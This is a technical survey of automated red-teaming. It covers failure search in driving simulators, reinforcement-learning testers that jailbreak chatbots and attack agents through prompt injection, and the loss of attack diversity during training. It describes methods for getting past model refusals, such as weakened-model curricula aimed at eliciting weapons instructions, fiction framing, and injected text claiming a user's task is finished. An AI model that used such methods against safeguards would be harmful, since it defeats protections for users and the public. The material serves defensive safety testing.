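1. The program picks a cell from the store at random, favouring cells that look valuable and cells it has rarely used.
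2. It returns to that cell by replaying the disturbances that led there.
3. From there it chooses disturbances at random until the run ends.
4. It stores every new cell it passes. If it reaches a known cell with a better score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old version.

With the settings used in the experiments, a cell that the program has never started from gets about three times the weight it will have after one use, other things being equal. An ordinary random search would have to repeat the whole lucky sequence to get back to such a cell.

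In the video game, a cell is a compressed description of the game's state. Koren and Kochenderfer treated the simulator as a black box, so they defined a cell by the step number and the rounded disturbance at that step. But very different situations can then share a cell. For example, a pedestrian in the middle of the road and one still at the kerb share a cell if both make a similar movement at step 20, and the program keeps only one of the two histories. The method also needs exact replay, as the seed search in the aircraft tests does.

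They compared it with deep reinforcement learning and tree search on a pedestrian crossing, giving each method 100 iterations per scene.

| Scene | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: miss distance in the reward, pedestrian starts 4 m away, 50 steps | finds the likeliest failure | finds failures | finds the least likely failure |
| Medium: no miss distance, 6 m away, 50 steps | finds none | finds the likelier failure | finds failures |
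| Hard: as medium, but 100 steps | finds none | finds none | finds failures |

Koren and Kochenderfer attribute the collapse of deep reinforcement learning in the medium scene to the missing distance reward. But they also moved the pedestrian, and in the easy scene an average pedestrian walks into the car without help from the tester, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

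The hard scene covers the same five seconds as the medium one but uses steps half as long. For the same car and crossing, a developer using tree search would have reported a failure at one step length and none at the other.

Go-Explore's weakness is that it tends to find unlikely failures, because it explores with uniformly random disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer added a second phase that trains a neural network to improve on the failure already found. The second phase raised the likelihood of the failures from all three methods, but in the easy scene Go-Explore with this phase still did worse than deep reinforcement learning without it.

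### Working backward from a cheap failure

That second phase uses the *backward algorithm*, which starts training near the end of a successful run. Suppose a crash needs five unusual movements in a row, and the tester makes each one by chance 10% of the time. It would succeed once in 100,000 runs from the beginning, but once in ten if it started just before the last movement. Once it has learned that movement, it can start one movement earlier and again has only one new movement to learn.

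The obvious catch is that the algorithm needs a failure to start from. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, took theirs from a cheap simulator and used it to find a failure in an expensive one:

1. A tester learns to cause a crash in the cheap simulator.
2. The program replays its disturbances in the expensive simulator, whether or not they cause a crash there.
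3. Training starts ten steps before the end of that run.
4. Each time a batch of runs includes a failure, the starting point moves four steps earlier.
5. If a starting point produces no failure within a set number of rounds, training moves to an earlier one anyway. After five such moves in a row, the program rejects the original crash as an artefact of the cheap simulator.

The first, shortest runs rule out many false leads, so rejecting them takes little computation. The researchers tried the method on a pedestrian crossing with four kinds of difference between the simulators. The table gives the number of steps before the first failure.

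| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Cheap steps | Expensive steps, direct training | Expensive steps, backward | Backward, reusing the cheap tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Positions and speeds rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth the car's measurements | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
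| No model of the car's laser sensor | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

The failures were also more likely to occur than those found by direct training in every comparison. However, in three of the four cases, the backward method used more steps in total than direct training, counting both fast and slow ones. In the third row, it saves 26,200 slow steps but adds 112,000 fast ones, so it saves time overall only if a fast step takes less than about 23% as long as a slow one.

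That condition is easy to meet with an industrial simulator. In Nvidia's DriveSim, the method found a failure after 4,060 steps, which took ten hours, or about nine seconds per step. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take more than four days. The system under test was still the same simple driving model, and Koren and colleagues did not run direct training in DriveSim for comparison.

Reusing the tester trained in the low-compute simulator was fastest where it worked, but in other trials it found no failure while a fresh tester did. The suspected cause is that the reused tester had become too confident in its choices during that training and no longer varied them enough to find a slightly different crash.

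### Two levels of decision in a conversation

In a long conversation, the tester may write several hundred tokens over many turns before the system under test does anything wrong, and a single score at the end doesn't show which message helped. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) splits the tester into two levels. The upper level reads the conversation and the goal, then writes a short guide for the next message, such as a role to adopt. The lower level receives the conversation and the guide, but not the goal, and writes the message token by token.

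The upper level's reward for a turn is the harm score of the reply minus the harm score of the tester's message. Each score is the probability that LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, gives to the label "unsafe". An innocent message with a score of 0.2 that draws a reply with a score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.5. An openly harmful message at 0.9 that draws a reply at 0.95 gets only 0.05. A second network estimates how much reward later turns will bring, so a harmless opening can still count as a good move.

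The lower level gets credit for individual tokens. The program blanks out a token, recalculates the scores and treats the difference as that token's contribution. It also blanks out pairs, because two words can carry the same meaning. Suppose a message scores 0.6 for hostility with either of two words present and 0.1 with neither. Blanking one word changes nothing, but blanking both lowers the score by 0.5. The average of these two changes is 0.25, so the tester loses 0.25 points for each word.

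The calculation reuses the original reply instead of generating a new one with the system under test for the altered message, so it measures which words affected the classifier's scores. These may differ from the words that caused the reply.

Belaire and colleagues tested how much each level adds, using Llama-3.1 8B as the system under test.

| Tester | Success within five turns |
|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2% |
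| Only the lower level trained, with guides from an untrained upper level | 47.0% |
| Only the upper level trained | 40.7% |
| Lower level alone, without guides | 31.2% |
| Neither level trained | 2.1% |

Guides from an untrained upper level already added 16 points. In another test, with 30 turns, a version that chose from ten ready-made guides succeeded against the same model 96.0% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the version that wrote its own. Against GPT-4o, the version that wrote its own guides did better, succeeding 55.0% of the time compared with 43.5%. Much of the benefit on the easier model seems to come simply from having varied instructions.

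The 75.2% rate was measured when Llama saw only the latest message. When it saw the whole conversation, as a real chatbot normally does, the rate was 62.5%. Against GPT-5.4-mini with the whole conversation, the tester succeeded 41.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the best of seven other methods.

The method depends on a harm score that gives sensible values for individual messages. Training with a different classifier, ShieldGemma 2B, reduced success against Llama from 75.2% to 62.2%. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no such score. They also leave to future work agents with tools, where a failure is often a single wrong action.

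### Rewarding a failure before it happens

In its 2025 report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, the nonprofit research lab Transluce introduced the *propensity bound* (PRBO), a way to score prompts that have never caused a failure. Its researchers were looking for rare behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. They used answers from a separate *proposal model* to get a smoother reward, as Schwettmann explains in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*.

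The proposal model is a version of the system under test that shows the behaviour more readily. For a prompt x, the program draws an answer y from the proposal model and gives the tester the reward:

R(x, y) = λS(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

S is the judge's score, λ is its weight, p is the probability of the answer under the original system, and q is its probability under the proposal model. The last two terms penalise answers that the original system would be much less likely to give than the proposal model.

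Suppose S runs from −100 to 0, with 0 for an answer that fully shows the behaviour. After prompt A, the proposal model gives such an answer with log q = −40, and the original system gives it with log p = −70, so the reward is −30. After prompt B, log q = −41 and log p = −55, so the reward is −14. Sampling from the original system would almost certainly return harmless answers to both prompts, because even e^(−14) is less than one in a million. But B's reward is 16 points higher than A's, so the tester can learn from the difference.

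PRBO is a bound because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. This gives:

log E_p[ e^(λS) ] ≥ E_q[ λS + log p − log q ]

The right-hand side is the average reward. On the left, e^(λS) is 1 for a full success and close to 0 for a clear failure, so its average is roughly the original system's success rate, plus a small contribution from partial successes. A tester that raises the right-hand side therefore raises a lower bound on the left.

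The minimum can be far below the true rate. If the original system would give the same harmful advice in words that the proposal model never uses, p is tiny for every answer the program samples, and a good prompt gets a poor reward. A later version of the method also samples an answer from the original system and uses the larger reward. Both versions need p and q, so they work only where the tester's owner can read these probabilities.

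According to a summary of the work in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used PRBO on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The trained testers found previously unknown, ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

### Training on easier versions first

In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) keep the judge's ordinary score but train the tester first on a version of the system that is easier to break, then on harder versions as it improves. Uesato and colleagues had already used the failures of weaker agents to help find those of a stronger one in 2018. Like PRBO, the curriculum method builds on the investigator framework of Li and colleagues.

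To weaken a model, the researchers trained an *adapter*, a small set of changes to its weights, on answers that comply with 2,704 harmful or borderline requests. They then applied the adapter at a chosen strength α:

weights = original weights + α × adapter

The curriculum uses six versions of the model, with α falling from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. At α = 1 the model rarely refuses, and at α = 0 it is the original. Training for a single goal follows the usual GRPO loop, with 64 prompts in a group and scores from a judge between 0 and 100. Whenever a group's mean score reaches 60, training moves to the next harder version. Once it reaches the original model, it stays there for the rest of the 400 updates.

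Burzyński and colleagues deliberately chose goals with sparse rewards. The goals were to obtain instructions for making chemical weapons, explosives and illegal drugs, and only a score of 100 counted as a success. A tester without reinforcement learning had failed at each goal in about 5,100 attempts against the original model, but had succeeded easily against a weakened one. By the 3/p rule, its success rate on each goal against the original model was probably below 0.06%, so at least 96% of groups of 64 attempts would contain no success.

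They compared the curriculum with PRBO and with direct training on the original model. The table gives average success rates per attempt over three training runs for each of four goals, from lowest to highest.

| System under test | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 0, 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0, 10% | 0.4, 0.9, 11, 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0, 0, 0, 0% | 0, 0, 0, 0% | 0.3, 5, 11, 34% |
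| gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0, 0, 16% | about 0% on all | 26, 33, 59, 61% |

The curriculum did best in all twelve cases, though some of its runs against Gemma found nothing. Several of these figures are lower because an attempt counts as a success only if it meets all six of the judge's criteria. On the goal with a 0.4% success rate, nearly 79% of attempts met at least four. PRBO also made some progress that its success rate doesn't show. On one goal, 70% of its attempts met at least half of the criteria, though none met all six.

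The curriculum's advantage over direct training depends on how sparse the reward is. Burzyński and colleagues also tried the four Gemma goals on gpt-oss-120b, where most were much easier. Direct training succeeded in 86 to 91% of attempts on three of the goals, slightly more often than the curriculum. It never succeeded on the fourth, where the curriculum reached 71%.

Results changed when they trained one tester on eight goals at once and measured it on 39 others.

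| System under test | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

PRBO did best on both models, for both the eight training goals and the 39 new ones. A mixed set of goals may be a curriculum in itself, because what the tester learns from easy goals helps with hard ones. This fits the strong result for direct training on gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't explain why PRBO gained so much more than the curriculum did. The new goals also involved dangerous substances, so the test is weak evidence about unrelated kinds of failure.

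Burzyński and colleagues looked for the cause of PRBO's poor single-goal results. The tester often refused to write attacks even after training. When they removed those refusals beforehand, one of three runs succeeded. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 didn't help in any run. PRBO is also sensitive to its settings. Of the 17 combinations they tried on one goal, one reached 20% success, another reached 0.8%, and the rest reached zero. Their proposal model differed from Transluce's, and they used the best combination for every goal, so a version tuned for each goal might do better.

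The curriculum was less sensitive to its settings, as long as the steps between versions were small. With three versions, all three runs reached the original model and then failed on it, because the jump from α = 0.5 to 0 was too large. Eleven versions worked about as well as six. With a threshold of 20 instead of 60, one run in three got stuck. A threshold of 90 nearly doubled the training steps needed to reach the original model.

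A run for one goal cost about $50, so price is unlikely to stop many developers, but lack of access might, because someone has to modify the model's weights. Judge error is another concern, since different judges agreed on 78 to 90% of pass or fail verdicts. In addition, gpt-oss-120b was both the judge and one of the systems under test, and the other judges tended to give its answers lower scores.

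### Failures that do not resemble the guide

A tester that learns from near misses or easier targets will look for failures that resemble them. Koren and colleagues hope that most failures in the slow simulator also occur in the fast one, but concede that some may have no close counterpart there, and that starting the backward algorithm from a failure in the fast simulator could make those harder to find. In their laser sensor test, the starting run contained no sensor errors because the fast simulator had no laser sensor. Training could add such errors later, but the tester would have had no starting run for a crash that depended entirely on them.

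The weakened models in the curriculum differ from the original mainly in how often they refuse, so a tester trained on them learns to get past refusals. In the runs that Burzyński and colleagues inspected, testers with different goals and random starts arrived at similar strategies. But many failures have nothing to do with refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about a lifeboat dilemma in Russian, and that another model made a sexual advance to someone who had asked how to clean grout. Reducing refusals might not make either failure more common, and then the weakened models wouldn't help a tester find it. Burzyński and colleagues note that other kinds of behaviour would need their own series of weakened models, which means someone has to think of the behaviour first.

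A developer can reduce the risk by spending part of the budget on unguided attempts. One of the two searches that Chowdhury and colleagues used was roughly of this kind, generating and testing many prompts. By the 3/p rule, 10,000 independent prompts have a 95% chance of triggering any failure that occurs on at least 0.03% of such prompts. The judge would still have to recognise the failure, and a judge told to look for dangerous advice could pass a harmless answer in the wrong language.

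## Why a successful tester stops exploring

Once a tester has found a failure that it can cause again, it loses reward by looking for a different one. The crosswalk search, in which all 25 failures followed one pattern, is typical. Even a tester that solves its task perfectly will settle on one kind of failure, because that is usually what earns the highest expected reward. Poor exploration and badly chosen settings, which engineers often blame, can make the problem worse.

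### Two kinds of failure

Suppose a chatbot gives a prohibited answer to 90% of requests wrapped in a story and to 80% of requests phrased as a translation task. A tester writes only these two kinds of prompt, and w is the share that are stories. Its expected reward per attempt is:

0.9w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 + 0.1w

This is highest when w = 1, so the best tester writes only stories. An even split between stories and translations would earn 0.85, only 0.05 points less per attempt. The developer learns about the fault that stories expose but not the one that translations expose, even though translations work four times out of five. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, concluded that a language model trained on reward alone unavoidably ends up producing only what earns the most reward.

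The usual safeguard is the KL penalty. If the original model wrote stories and translations equally often, and each kind counts as a single prompt, the objective becomes:

0.8 + 0.1w − β[ w log(w/0.5) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/0.5) ]

Its slope is 0.1 − β log(w/(1 − w)). At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives:

w/(1 − w) = e^(0.1/β)

| β | Odds of a story over a translation | Share of stories | Expected success rate |
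|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 85.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 87.3% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 88.8% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% | 89.9% |
| 0.005 | 485 million to 1 | practically 100% | 90.0% |

From the top row to the bottom, the success rate rises by less than five points, while translations fall from nearly half of all prompts to none.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two outputs that start out equally likely. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better output about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. They therefore see the loss of variety as a consequence of solving the problem correctly.

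If β is raised too far, the trained tester still writes mostly harmless prompts. Suppose the original model writes each kind of attack once in a million prompts and otherwise writes harmless ones. With β = 0.1, about 99% of the trained tester's prompts are still harmless. With β = 0.05, 87% are stories, 12% are translations and 1% are harmless, which would suit the developer. But to choose that value in advance, the developer would need to know the success rates and starting odds of faults nobody has found yet.

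### When both failures pay the same

If stories and translations both succeeded 90% of the time, the ideal tester would write them in the same ratio as the original model, whatever the value of β. If the original model wrote 100 stories for every translation, the ideal tester would too. Keeping this ratio stops the tester from abandoning a failure that the original model already reaches often, but it doesn't increase the share of a rare one.

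Even this limited protection applies only to the end point of training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the path towards it, using an idealised learner with no KL penalty that can adjust the probability of each outcome separately. If p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward, then the log-odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate:

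pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The learner reinforces each outcome in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes earn the same reward but one is twice as common, the learner reinforces the more common one twice as strongly, which makes it even more common.

Suppose stories and translations always succeed, but the tester starts out writing 2% stories, 1% translations and 97% prompts that fail. Following the equation from there gives:

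| Prompts that fail | Stories | Translations | Stories per translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 1% | 2 |
| 50% | 43% | 7% | 6 |
| 1% | 97% | 2% | 51 |

A small head start, possibly an accident of the original model's habits, has become near-total dominance. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. But their equation suggests that a tester that starts out succeeding with both kinds of prompt would hardly narrow at all, because every advantage shrinks towards zero once nearly all attempts succeed. Most of the narrowing happens while success goes from rare to common, and a tester facing a fairly safe system has to go through that stage.

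A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards their starting values, but with a small β this may take much longer than the training run. Real neural networks can't adjust each outcome separately, so the equation is only a guide. In a small experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a program with GRPO on a grid with four equally rewarding regions. The program put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for varied actions.

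### Measuring the loss of variety

In November 2026, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this process in a tester for language models. The aim was to reproduce a loss of variety that Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, had reported when training a tester and its target together. The tester was Qwen2.5-14B, and the system under test was Microsoft's small model Phi-4-mini. One round of training went like this:

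1. The tester writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests from AdvBench.
2. The system under test answers them, and a classifier marks each answer as a success or a failure.
3. GRPO updates the tester. A success earns 1 and anything else earns 0, with no reward for variety and a KL weight of 0.005.
4. The tester writes a new set of attacks and gets a second update.
5. The system under test gets an update of its own, which trains it to refuse attacks that worked and to keep answering harmless requests.

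Tava ran twelve rounds, which gave 24 tester updates, and repeated this three times. The KL weight matches the last row of the story example, but the two are only roughly comparable because this penalty works token by token and GRPO rescales the rewards.

After each update, the tester wrote eight attacks for each of 26 requests outside the training set. A separate model converted every attack into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each request b, Tava averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of attacks. This distance is zero when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Writing d_b(u) for the average after update u, the measure of variety is:

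retention(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

The sums run over the requests, and update 0 is the untrained tester. In one run the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, a retention of 0.60. Before training, Tava decided to count diversity as lost only if the whole 95% confidence interval for retention was below 0.75. Tava checked this every eight updates, on newly written attacks.

| Run | Retention after 8 updates | After 16 | After 24 | First attack succeeds, before and after training |
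|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4%, 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0%, 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0%, 77% |

Tava measured success against the original Phi-4-mini, so the updates to the system under test don't affect the last column. All three runs met the criterion only at the end. With eight attempts per request, the success rate reached 100% in every run, so a developer who followed only that number would have missed that variety fell by more than a third.

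Variety rose before it declined. In Run 1, retention reached 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In Run 2, it reached 1.66 after the second update. A developer who measured variety only early in training could have concluded that training increases it. Success can also improve well before variety falls below its starting level. After eight updates, the tester in Run 1 succeeded on its first attack for 42% of the requests, and its attacks were still slightly more varied than the untrained tester's.

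Tava decided when to stop after seeing some of the results. At update 22, the intervals for all three runs lay below the 0.75 threshold, and Tava chose, partly for budget reasons, to end after the next check. Stopping at a favourable moment makes the final intervals look more certain than they are, especially since retention fluctuated a lot. In Run 1, it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again. The timing of the stop weakens the evidence that retention fell below 0.75 more than the evidence that it declined. Variety on the 96 training requests also fell by about a third in each run.

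### What embedding distance leaves out

Part of the measured decline in variety comes from attacks getting longer. Even before training, long attacks had embeddings more similar to one another than short attacks did, and by the end of training the average attack was between 1.2 and 2.1 times its original length. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, final retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. The intervals around these figures extend above 0.75 but stay below 1, so variety still fell, though probably by less than the headline figures imply.

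Distance also doesn't measure how many strategies the tester uses, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in coverage. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven families, such as requests framed as fiction and requests for the content in another format. Across the runs, fictional and other hypothetical framings grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the end, this family made up 79% of successes in Run 1 but only 32% in Run 3, where three other families made up between 17% and 30% each. Yet both runs had a final retention of 0.63.

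A developer would care a great deal about that difference. But the family labels are only a rough guide, because they come from the same embeddings as the distance measure. Nobody labelled the strategies by hand, so the experiment can't show how many distinct strategies the tester lost.

### Where the narrowing begins

One possible cause is that the system under test learns to refuse more attacks, so the tester narrows to those that still work. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, checked this with three new runs that started from the same models and random seed. One repeated the earlier procedure, one froze the system under test, and one halved the tester's learning rate.

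| Run | Retention after 12 updates | After 24 | Attacks that succeed after 12 updates | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models learn | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| System under test frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Both learn, tester at half the rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

The tester narrowed sooner when the system under test was frozen. Its retention dropped below 0.75 after 10 updates, compared with 16 when both models learned, and the two runs ended with about the same retention. Updating the system under test therefore delayed the narrowing but did not prevent it.

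The reason for the delay is unclear. Attacks that resembled an earlier success kept their advantage after an update, even though one would expect the update to make old attacks fail and force the tester to try others. They succeeded about 14 percentage points more often than other attacks just after an update, and about 13 points more often at other times. Each update was small, at about 12 optimisation steps, so stronger ones might have a different effect. Chance may also explain part of the delay, since there was only one run of each kind. The first two runs in the table had identical settings until after the second update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point.

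The lower learning rate seems to preserve variety mainly by slowing the tester's learning. After 12 updates, the tester with the lower rate had lost almost none of its variety, but it had also learned little. When 50 to 60% of its attacks succeeded, its average retention was 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the tester with the normal learning rate and a changing target.

Tava's records suggest that the reward is the source of the narrowing. Successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks at all 72 updates in the three original runs. GRPO makes successful attacks more likely, so each new set tends to come from a narrower range. In the run where both models learned, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7 to 16% of attacks around updates 7 to 11, and in 83 to 88% over the last four updates. Late in the run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the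 others 52%, the same ten-point gap as in the story example. The tester had largely stopped using the others, even though they still worked about half the time.

This fits the derivation but doesn't prove it. A tester may also execute an attack better because it has practised it more, which would make the common opening look stronger than it is. Tava did not change the reward to see whether the narrowing would stop, and did not measure how each update changed the probability of particular attacks.

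### New wording, old strategy

The follow-up also measured variety in wording by comparing the three-word sequences in different attacks on the same request. A score of 1 means that two attacks share no such sequence. The score was 0.95 after the first update and stayed within a few percent of that value in every run. The measure therefore showed little change in variety, even though most of the attacks had come to begin with the same four words.

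A tester that earns reward for varied wording can collect it while reusing the same strategy. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) studied two existing testers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, that attack agents through *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads while working for a user. To keep attacks varied, RL-Hammer already offered reward for different wording or distant embeddings, and PISmith gave a bonus for less predictable tokens. RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it earned this reward by changing capitalization and phrasing or by adding irrelevant text, while its strategy stayed the same.

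A *strategy* here is the way an attack displaces the user's instruction, for example by claiming that the user's task is already finished. Two attacks can use this strategy and share almost no words. Different names, addresses and account numbers also make attacks look different without changing how they work. Tests of chatbots have the same problem. *CoFiBreak* (2026) reports that embedding distance does not separate the method of an attack from the request behind it.

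He and colleagues therefore tried to measure strategies directly:

1. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task.
2. An algorithm condenses these descriptions into a shorter list of recurring strategies.
3. Another model rates, from 1 to 5, how fully the listed strategies explain an attack from a separate collection that the tester never saw.
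4. The program rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and averages them.

They repeated this every 25 training steps, using all the successes up to that point. The score should keep rising if a tester keeps discovering strategies that other attackers use. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 against Qwen3-4B and 0.35 against Llama-3.1 8B. PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down after the first two measurements. Both testers were still finding successful attacks, but the new ones seemed to be mostly rewordings of a few strategies.

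The downward drift is a reason to doubt the measure, because a growing collection of attacks can't lose a strategy it already contains. He and colleagues suspect that repeated strategies crowd out rarer ones when the algorithm condenses the list. They did not check the model's ratings against human judgements. Still, a tester they rewarded for new strategies reached about 0.60 and 0.77, so scores above the low plateaus were possible.

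### Repairs based on a narrow search

Developers often train a system on the attacks that a tester found, so the system can remain vulnerable to attacks the tester missed. He and colleagues compared PISmith and RL-Hammer on this too. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith was clearly the better tester by the usual standard. It succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the 560 training tasks, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and produced 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 4,282.

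They then trained agents on each set of attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by having the agent imitate correct behaviour. They tested these agents with three unfamiliar attack methods on 40 new tasks. The table gives the number of tasks on which the most successful of the three worked.

| Agent and type of repair | Repaired with RL-Hammer's attacks | Repaired with PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
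| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks led to a weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. The others are one or two tasks out of 40 and could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that a higher success rate in testing doesn't guarantee a better repair. They are weaker evidence that poor coverage is the reason, since the two sets of attacks also differed in size and in how the testers produced them. He et al. acknowledge that they have not shown that coverage is the only cause.

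Reading the attacks one at a time won't reveal the problem either. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that each output of a collapsed model can score well, and that the collapse appears only in measures that compare many outputs.

In the chatbot example, suppose the developer makes 10,000 attempts with a tester trained at β = 0.005. About 9,000 succeed, all of them stories. The developer then trains the chatbot until every recorded attack fails, and the measured success rate drops from 90% to zero. If this training fixes only stories, requests phrased as translations still work 80% of the time. Running the same tester again would not expose them, because it would write a translation only about once in 485 million attempts. Training the tester further would hardly help, since the reward would be zero on practically every attempt. A new tester that starts from the original model would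 write translations half the time and find one that works within a few attempts.

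## Rewarding the tester for breadth

If attacks that use stories succeed 90% of the time and attacks that use translations succeed 80%, a tester rewarded only for success maximizes its reward by using only stories. A developer who wants to find both kinds of failure has to change the reward. Researchers have rewarded testers for new wording, new goals and new strategies, and have trained them to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward. Other methods train no tester and instead keep an archive with a place for each kind of attack.

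### A bonus for novelty

The simplest change is to pay extra for attacks that differ from earlier ones. Corso and colleagues had done this for the paths of pedestrians in 2019. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, did it for prompts, with the objective:

maximise E[ J(y) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ_E × H(π)

J(y) is the judge's score for the answer y, and H(π) is the entropy of the tester's output. B₁ falls as the prompt x shares more word sequences with the tester's earlier prompts, and B₂ falls as the embedding of x gets closer to theirs. The program stores every prompt from training to compare against, so the reward for an attack falls as the tester repeats it.

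The weights are hard to set. Suppose the bonus is λ times the share of earlier attempts that were of a different kind, and w is the share of stories so far. A story then earns 0.9 + λ(1 − w) on average, and a translation earns 0.8 + λw. The tester shifts towards whichever earns more until both earn the same, at w = 0.5 + 0.05/λ. But the tester can also keep earning λ without ever causing a failure, by writing harmless prompts that are each unlike anything before.

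| Weight λ | Stories | Translations | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| 5 | 18% | 16% | 66% |

The right weight also depends on how safe the chatbot is. If stories and translations succeeded only 9% and 8% of the time, 66% of the prompts would already be harmless at a weight of 0.5.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a very small language model, as the tester. In one experiment, it added words to film reviews to make another copy of GPT-2 produce toxic text. The tester with the bonus succeeded about as often as one without it, and its prompts were more varied in wording and embedding. Against two models that follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and also succeeded more often. Raising the KL penalty instead of adding the bonus made the prompts more varied but less successful. Making the tester's word choices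 more random added less variety than the bonus did.

The tester also found 196 prompts for which a classifier rated Llama 2 7B Chat's replies toxic, although the model's developers had reported a rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. Some of these ratings may be mistakes. The published examples include a denial that college football is a real activity, which the classifier gave a 51% chance of being toxic, and a claim that a child cannot do anything for a parent, which it gave an 85% chance. Both replies are strange, but few people would call them toxic. A novelty bonus could make such errors more common, because a prompt odd enough to cause a misclassification earns both the bonus and the reward for toxicity.

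Later comparisons were less favourable. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried the novelty bonus against the same Llama 2 model, with LlamaGuard as the judge. None of the 10,000 prompts scored above 0.2 out of 1. The prompts varied widely, with an average cosine distance of 0.85, but they were harmless, as in the bottom row of the table.

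The bonus isn't tied to a list of topics, so the tester could in principle find a kind of failure that nobody had thought of. But it can also earn the bonus by rewording the same story, as RL-Hammer did.

### A separate goal for every attack

A tester can't settle on one prompt if each attempt has a different goal and earns a reward only for reaching it. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write thousands of goals. Training then goes like this:

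1. For each goal, the language model also writes a yes-or-no question that a judge can answer about the reply, such as whether it explains a particular crime in detail.
2. The tester receives the goal with a plain example of an attack, which seldom works, and writes its own.
3. The judge scores the reply.
4. The program tells the tester how it did and asks for a different attack on the same goal. This continues until the tester has written five.

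The reward is a product:

R = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

Similarity to the example counts only for the first attack, and difference from earlier attacks counts only for later ones. The reward includes brevity because the tester could otherwise make attacks look different by adding arbitrary text. Multiplying the scores keeps the tester from neglecting any of them. For example, an attack that scores 1 for success but exactly repeats an earlier attack scores 0 for difference, so it earns nothing. If the program added the two scores instead, that attack would earn as much as one that scored 0.5 on both.

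Two attacks about different crimes can use the same trick, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column. Their embeddings still differ because their topics do. Beutel and colleagues therefore identified the directions in the embedding space that distinguish the goals and removed them before measuring similarity. They treated what remained as the attack's style.

In the main test, testers about the size of GPT-3.5 attacked GPT-4 Turbo. They were trained on 5,000 goals and tested on 654 others. The figures are averages over ten attacks per goal. The two diversity scores are based on cosine similarity, and higher scores mean more varied attacks.

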